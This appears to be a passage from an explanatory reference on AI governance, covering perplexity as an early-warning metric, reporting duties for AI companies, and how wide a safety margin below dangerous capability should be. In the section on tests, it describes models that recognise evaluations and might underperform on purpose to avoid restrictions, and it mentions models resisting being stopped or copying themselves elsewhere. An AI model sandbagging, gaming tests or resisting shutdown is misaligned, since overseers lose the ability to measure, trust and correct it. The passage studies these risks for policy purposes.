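In late 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that companies could share. Developers begin by pretraining a language model, which means teaching it to predict the next token in vast amounts of text. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Companies usually quote the logarithm:

*log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)*

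*N* is the number of tokens in the test text, and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better, and perfect prediction would score 0.

OpenAI published the scores of its own models. Pachocki reports that a model with a score of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he thinks an equally sudden change is plausible in AI research. Mowshowitz reports that Microsoft published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Assuming natural logarithms, a model at 0.819 typically gives the right token a probability of 44%, and a model at 0.76 gives it 47%, so a small gain in prediction can evidently accompany a large gain in ability.

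Perplexity is attractive as an early sign because a company knows it as soon as pretraining ends, before turning the model into a product or an automated researcher. It is also harder for a model to fake than an exam score, because pretraining rewards only good prediction. Cotra called it "a natural metric to track and create limits around".

The main objection is that perplexity doesn't measure gains from post-training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far more capable. OpenAI made nearly all of that progress through post-training. A perplexity cap in 2023 would hardly have slowed it, and a company under such a cap today would have a strong incentive to focus on post-training.

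Comparisons between companies are also difficult, because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage and each makes errors that add up to 200. If one company's method cuts the passage into 250 tokens and the other's cuts it into 200 longer ones, the first model's average error per token is 0.8 and the second's is 1.0. Dividing by the number of bytes instead would give both the same result. The companies would also need a common test text that none of them had trained on. Microsoft could compare its models with OpenAI's only because it uses the same tokens and had access to OpenAI's test data.

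Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little test text. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right.

Even a perfect measurement would not show which score is dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Mowshowitz's post includes an extrapolation that scores of about 0.68 to 0.70 will bring further transformative abilities, without specifying which ones. A government could use the scores to see that a company was progressing quickly, but not yet to decide which score should count as the line.

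Anthropic had not published comparable scores. Mowshowitz thinks American securities law might prevent it from doing so until 14 December, when the quiet period after its share sale ends.

### Tests that models recognise, and models that outsiders never see

Most of the early signs come from tests, so their reliability depends on how hard the model tries. In November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor published a METR note on the cues that reveal a test. They had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability, and found that recent models increasingly tell the two kinds apart. Often the model notices that its surroundings look fake or that the task is a trap.

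This skill interferes more with tests for resistance to being stopped than with tests for automated research, because a model's inclination to resist shows up only in tests of its behaviour. A model might still underperform on research tests because it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions, and a company that wanted to avoid reaching its own threshold might not look hard for the cause.

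Everyday use is a partial check on test scores. If a model scored poorly on research tests but researchers would rather lose 40% of their colleagues than lose the model, someone should investigate the mismatch. This check would miss a model that underperformed everywhere, but such a model would also do little to speed up research.

Outsiders also cannot test a model that they don't know exists. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. These models accounted for the employees' highest estimates. Mowshowitz writes that, with the internal models on the chart, one can no longer argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The public models alone would still allow that argument.

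METR's update of 20 November added new tasks but covers only public models. The best public measurements therefore show what companies could do some months earlier, and this delay matters more the faster research goes.

### What companies would have to report

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports from AI companies, both to governments and to independent auditors. The reports would cover:

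- **Likelihood of an explosion:** how far chips, data, long training runs and tasks that resist automation hold research back, and how the company divides its research budget among people, experiments and running AI researchers.
- **Onset:** the fraction of research contributions that AI makes, and how quickly methods are becoming more efficient.
- **Control:** how the company decides to use a research system more widely, where AI influences high-stakes research decisions, who oversees it, and what has gone wrong.

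Economists lack the budget figures, so Whitfill and Wu had to assume the share of computing power that goes to experiments. Whether a shortage of chips would stall the loop depends partly on that share.

Existing rules do not supply the data. According to Chan and colleagues, mandatory reporting either does not properly cover AI research inside companies or does not specify what to report. Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND in October 2026, found no systematic reporting on the share of research that is automated, the computing power used for AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. The last is probably the hardest to report, because an idea that a researcher develops over a week of conversation with a model is hard to credit to either one. It would also be the best indicator of whether people still matter to the research.

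OpenAI agrees that reporting should be compulsory. The usual objection, which Anthropic made when it redacted METR's assessment, is that such figures could help rivals go faster. Confidential reports to a government would largely answer this objection, but the public would have to trust the government. Once the figures had consequences, companies might also redefine their tasks to keep the numbers down. To catch this, auditors would need the raw records as well as the totals.

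### Which signs could come in time?

Measurements of a laboratory's pace arrive too late to serve as a warning. Anthropic's acceleration began around October 2025, and METR reported it in November 2026, after eleven weeks of better access than any previous outsider had. Even then, the confidence interval for the speedup ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Distinguishing a trend from luck takes several new models, and each of them may already be helping to build the next. During METR's eleven-week assessment, Anthropic would have made about as much progress as it used to make in 22 weeks.

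The speed-up of individual researchers comes earlier but is too noisy to trust alone. A rise in self-reported productivity from about 6 to 12 probably means that something has changed, but a regulator could not use it to determine whether a limit of, say, 8 had been crossed.

Better warnings would come from tracking how often agents finish real tasks of increasing length and what share of research they lead, provided that someone outside the company audits both figures. These figures change months before the laboratory's pace does, and they show which kinds of work still depend on people. A new model's perplexity could add a warning before anyone puts the model to work. All three measures can raise false alarms, because AI might get very good at engineering and still be held back by poor judgment for years.

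Judgment is therefore the ability to watch. It is currently the clearest thing that human AI researchers have and their agents lack, so a sudden improvement in it would be the strongest sign that full automation was near. METR already has a crude test of judgment, which is whether its staff find any of the evaluations a model designs worth using. To give a government time to act, METR would have to test each new model before the company uses it for research, and for now it can do so only if the company invites it to.

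## How much margin would be needed below the earlier line?

A limit has to be set below the level where AI becomes dangerous, to leave time for a response. How far below depends on how fast AI improves, how quickly people respond, and which level they measure the margin from.

### Measuring from superintelligence or from automated research

Let *A* be the level of ability at which automated research becomes dangerous, and *S* the level of superintelligence. A margin measured down from *S* protects against automated research only if

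*margin > S − A*

Suppose that an index of AI ability puts *A* at 200 and *S* at 260, so that the gap between them is 60 points. (These numbers are invented.)

| Margin below superintelligence | Where the limit falls | Position relative to *A* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 240 | 40 points too high |
| 40 points | 220 | 20 points too high |
| 60 points | 200 | Exactly at *A* |
| 80 points | 180 | 20 points below *A* |

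If AI gains 15 points a year, a margin of 40 points lasts two years and eight months. But a limit with that margin would still let a developer legally build an automated researcher, and if the researcher made progress ten times as fast, the margin would last just over three months.

The further superintelligence is beyond automated research, the less a fixed margin below it helps. If *S* were at 300, even an 80-point margin would put the limit at 220, above *A*. So people who think the gap is large have more reason to measure from *A*. If AI systems at an even lower level, say 190, could resist being stopped, the margin should start there.

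On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A cap above *S* would leave the whole range between *A* and *S* unrestricted, so other rules would be needed to restrict automated research.

### A rule for the size of the margin

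The following rule is this reference's own illustration, and no developer or regulator uses it:

*margin = pace × response time + measurement error + largest step*

- The pace is the number of index points that the best systems gain per year while people are responding.
- The response time runs from the test result that reveals the crossing until development has actually stopped.
- The measurement error is how far a system's real ability might exceed its score, for example because it underperformed on purpose.
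- The largest step is the most that ability could rise between one test and the next.

The terms add up because the problems they cover can all occur in the same episode. For example, a system might score just below the limit, so its developer carries on. The next system is several points better, and its real ability is higher than its score. Nobody starts to respond until then, and development continues until the response is complete.

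The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by roughly 15 points a year. The table uses a response time of six months, and guesses of 3 points for the measurement error and 5 points for the largest step.

| Pace | Progress during the response | Total margin |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 7.5 points | 15.5 points |
| Double (30 a year) | 15 points | 23 points |
| Ten times (150 a year) | 75 points | 83 points |

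GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points more than GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier. At the present pace, keeping the margin therefore means giving up about a year of progress. At ten times the pace, the margin is almost five times the gap between those two models.

The row that applies depends on where the limit is. A margin below *A* has to cover progress before full automation, when the pace is probably closer to the first two rows. A margin below *S* has to cover progress after full automation, which Chan and colleagues estimate could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Stopping short of automated research might therefore take a margin of 23 points, and stopping short of superintelligence 83.

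The pace may also rise during the response. If it starts at 30 points a year and doubles smoothly over the six months, the systems gain about 22 points instead of 15. If it climbs from 15 to 150, they gain 29 instead of 7.5. A cautious regulator would use the pace expected at the end of the response, which is hard to predict. METR found that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled, while the best public models have stayed on the old trend of about 15 points a year.

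At the present pace, the error and the step make up more than half of the margin, so better and more frequent tests would shrink the margin as much as a faster response. At ten times the pace, the response time matters far more, and cutting it from six months to one would reduce the total margin from 83 points to 20.5.

Points on the index don't measure danger. A system that improves at mathematics can score higher without becoming a better researcher, and better research judgment might barely raise its score.

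Past steps are also a poor guide to the largest step. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then improved sharply by GPT-6.2, and that its next internal model is better still. An estimate of the largest step based on the flat period would have been much too small.

### The buffer that Anthropic tried

Anthropic once used a numerical margin. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), it promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute". This is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. If a better method makes a model as good as one trained with four times the computing power, effective compute has quadrupled even though the company used no more chips.

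Anthropic knew it could not stop exactly at a threshold, because models come in discrete sizes and serious tests take time. It therefore aimed to design tests that would trigger when a model was still a factor of six below the level of concern. This buffer was larger than the testing interval so that training could safely continue while staff ran the tests.

These figures are multiples, so the parts of the buffer multiply. In a sixfold buffer, a fourfold step between tests leaves a factor of 1.5 for everything else. In 2024 Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a factor of 1.5 lasts about six weeks. A month of testing and deciding would use up most of it and leave little for measurement error. If the pace doubled, the same factor would last about three weeks.

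The 2023 tests looked for help with weapons and early signs of self-replication. Anthropic guessed that automated AI research belonged to a higher danger level, for which it might test after every doubling or keep a wider buffer.

The sixfold buffer lasted 13 months. Reviewing its first year, Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer. Its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some tests had also left out basic ways of getting the best out of a model, such as asking it to reason step by step. Omitting them makes a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal because models' abilities were still improving smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

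In October 2024, Anthropic dropped its numerical buffer, explaining that the science of testing was "not currently mature enough" to say precisely how large a buffer should be. Instead, it had to argue that a model was "sufficiently" far from a threshold. It kept the fourfold trigger for testing but lengthened the three-month interval to six months, because the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over good ones.

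Nobody could have justified a figure of exactly six, so removing it avoided false precision. But a company that cannot tell how close its models are to a threshold has reason to keep a wider margin. "Sufficiently far" can mean whatever the company's executives accept.

Later experience suggests that measurement error was the largest problem. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which models had clearly approached a threshold but nobody could show that they had passed it. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, which was not enough to prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic added the safeguards anyway.

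By February 2026, the same had happened with automated research. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July, has no numerical buffer.

### Could the margin forbid today's systems?

If *A* is less than 23 points above today's best system, a margin of 23 points already puts that system over the limit. If *A* is only 5 points above GPT-6 Astra, the limit is also below GPT-5.

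*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, would cap new training runs below what existing models needed. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities and because setting the cap too high could be disastrous.

Critics can object that the less anyone knows about where *A* is, the wider the margin has to be and the more the rule forbids. In 2023 people knew even less, so the same argument would have justified banning the successors of GPT-4, which have been useful and so far have caused no catastrophe.

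That objection is strong against a margin chosen by imagining the worst case, but weaker against one that shrinks as knowledge improves. A government could start with a wide margin, pay for better tests, and raise the limit when the tests show that *A* is further away. It could also let people keep using existing systems, as MIRI's draft does, so that the limit affects only new ones. Both ideas depend on governments being willing to loosen an existing rule, which companies would have good reason to doubt.

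### What would a stop give up?

Chan and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and new manufacturing methods forward by years or decades. A margin that prevented an explosion would delay these benefits, and lifting the limit later would not help people who had already died of diseases the cures could have treated. Scher and colleagues also expect that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, expose sensitive information during inspections and require the United States to give up its technological lead.

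They consider these sacrifices justified because the alternative might be extinction, which would also end the medical benefits. Existing systems would also remain available for medicine. How much this reply helps depends on how long the halt lasts. At today's pace, 15.5 points is about a year of progress, but Scher and colleagues envisage a halt that could last decades. Whether there is a way to end the halt matters much more than a few points more or less in the margin.

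Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to commit to common limits that they will not cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone", Rosario (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. He did not say what the initial limit should be. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that one milestone he has in mind is a successor to today's monitors of models' written reasoning, and that the proposal leaves open who would verify it.

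Stopping could also delay safety research, since some of it needs the most advanced models. But a short stop can free people to do it. UA.News reports that while Anthropic delays training its next model, dozens of engineers have moved from developing model capabilities to areas such as safety and monitoring, and more than 100 others are following. The company also says it has fixed over 18,000 internal security weaknesses. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the delay, so Anthropic loses somewhat less progress, and the rest of the world gains somewhat less time, than the length of the stop suggests.

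### A margin that only one side keeps

If a rival is six months behind and both gain 15 points a year, the leader is 7.5 points ahead. If the leader stops 15.5 points below *A*, the rival passes it within six months and reaches *A* about a year after that. The margin then changes which company reaches *A* first and delays this by six months at most.

An agreement between countries would last longer, but not indefinitely. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Anthropic reasoned similarly about companies when it dropped its promise to pause. One of its executives saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

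A single developer cannot keep a margin wider than its lead, but stopping alone can still be worthwhile. It removes one competitor, and the leader can use its six-month lead to improve its security or persuade others to stop too.

Developers who agreed to stop together might break American antitrust law. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat such a pact as an illegal agreement among competitors to restrict output. Existing exemptions give only partial protection, so companies may need the government's involvement or a new law before they can keep a common margin.

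The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google, who signed the pro-coordination letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July, called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful. He still signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

### Which mistake is worse?

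A regulator can mistakenly stop a developer who is far from danger or let one cross the line. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a procedure for each mistake. If a test gave a warning too early, the company would pause, confirm that the model was harmless, write better tests and continue. If a model had already passed the threshold during training, the company would immediately lock down access to its weights, and executives would decide whether to delete them.

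Deleting the weights works only if nobody has stolen them and the system has not copied itself elsewhere. The staff also keep what they have learned about building such a model. Failing to notice that the line has been crossed may be irreversible, while a false alarm can often be undone.

This difference can be put into numbers. Let *p* be the chance that continuing crosses the line irreversibly, *L* the loss if it does, and *D* the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is the better bet if

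*p × L > (1 − p) × D*

If the loss is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, stopping is the better choice once *p* is above about 1%. The threshold rises to 9% if the loss is ten times as bad, and to 33% if it is twice as bad. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10%. That estimate covers all future AI, and the risk of training one more model is presumably much smaller. If a single decision to continue did carry a 10% risk, stopping would be the better choice as long as extinction was more than nine times as bad as a needless stop, and almost everyone would accept that it is.

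The formula also treats each alarm in isolation. A regulator who stops the industry whenever *p* reaches 1% will be wrong about 99 times in 100. After a few false alarms, companies and voters would stop believing the regulator, and they might ignore the alarm that mattered. Some false alarms also do permanent harm, since a start-up that runs out of money during a needless stop does not come back. So the inequality is a good reason to accept some false alarms, but not to stop at every small risk.

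### Three policies under the same uncertainty

Suppose today's best system is at 170 on the index, and the dangerous level *A* could be 187, 200 or 230. Stopping takes six months at 15 points a year, and the error and the step together add up to 8 points, as before. All of these levels are invented. A government could:

- order a stop now;
- order a stop 16 points below its best guess of 200;
- halve the pace now, and order a stop when there are clear signs that *A* is close.

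Halving the pace reduces the progress made during the response from 7.5 points to 3.75, so the order has to come at least 11.75 points below *A*.

| Policy | Order comes at | Ability could reach | *A* = 187 | *A* = 200 | *A* = 230 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 170 | 185.5 | In time | In time | In time |
| Stop at a stated distance | 184 | 199.5 | Too late | In time | In time |
| Slow down, signs clear 12 points before *A* | 12 below *A* | Just below *A* | In time | In time | In time |
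| Slow down, signs clear 8 points before *A* | 8 below *A* | Almost 4 above *A* | Too late | Too late | Too late |

Stopping now works in every column, but if *A* is 230 it gives up about three years of harmless progress at today's pace. Stopping at a stated distance gives up about two years, and fails if the best guess was too high. Slowing down is the best policy if the signs appear early, because it depends on where the line really is instead of on a guess. If the signs appear late, it fails wherever the line is.

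**Stopping now** requires the least detection, because inspectors only have to find out whether somebody is training a new system, not what it can do. They can do much of that by counting chips. Enforcement is much harder, because every capable country has to join. Scher and colleagues think their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but they warn that the spread of chips could make monitoring impossible later. If negotiations lasted two years, AI would gain another 30 points at today's pace, and the policy would in practice mean stopping at 200.

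**Stopping at a stated distance** depends on a measurement that every developer accepts and a good guess about *A*, and neither is available. Its advantage is that everyone knows in advance when they have to stop, so inspectors and lawyers can prepare, and a developer cannot argue about the evidence when it reaches that point. Enforcement is still difficult, because each company would want to be sure that its rivals had stopped at the same score.

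**Slowing down as signs accumulate** is the easiest policy to start because nobody has to agree on a number first. According to UA.News, Dario Amodei wants a law that would require companies to assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, and would let a regulator ban the release of models it considers too dangerous. Anthropic's policy also suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with milder requirements. But slowing down needs the best detection of the three policies, because each sign is open to dispute and a developer can always ask for one more test. It also only postpones crossing the line unless the government can eventually order a complete stop.

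A government can start preparing before it chooses between these policies. Chan and colleagues argue that preparations must be made in advance and activated as evidence emerges, because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. If inspectors, legal powers and a rehearsed shutdown cut the response time from six months to one, the margin needed at double today's pace would fall from 23 points to 10.5. The developers could then safely continue for about five more months.
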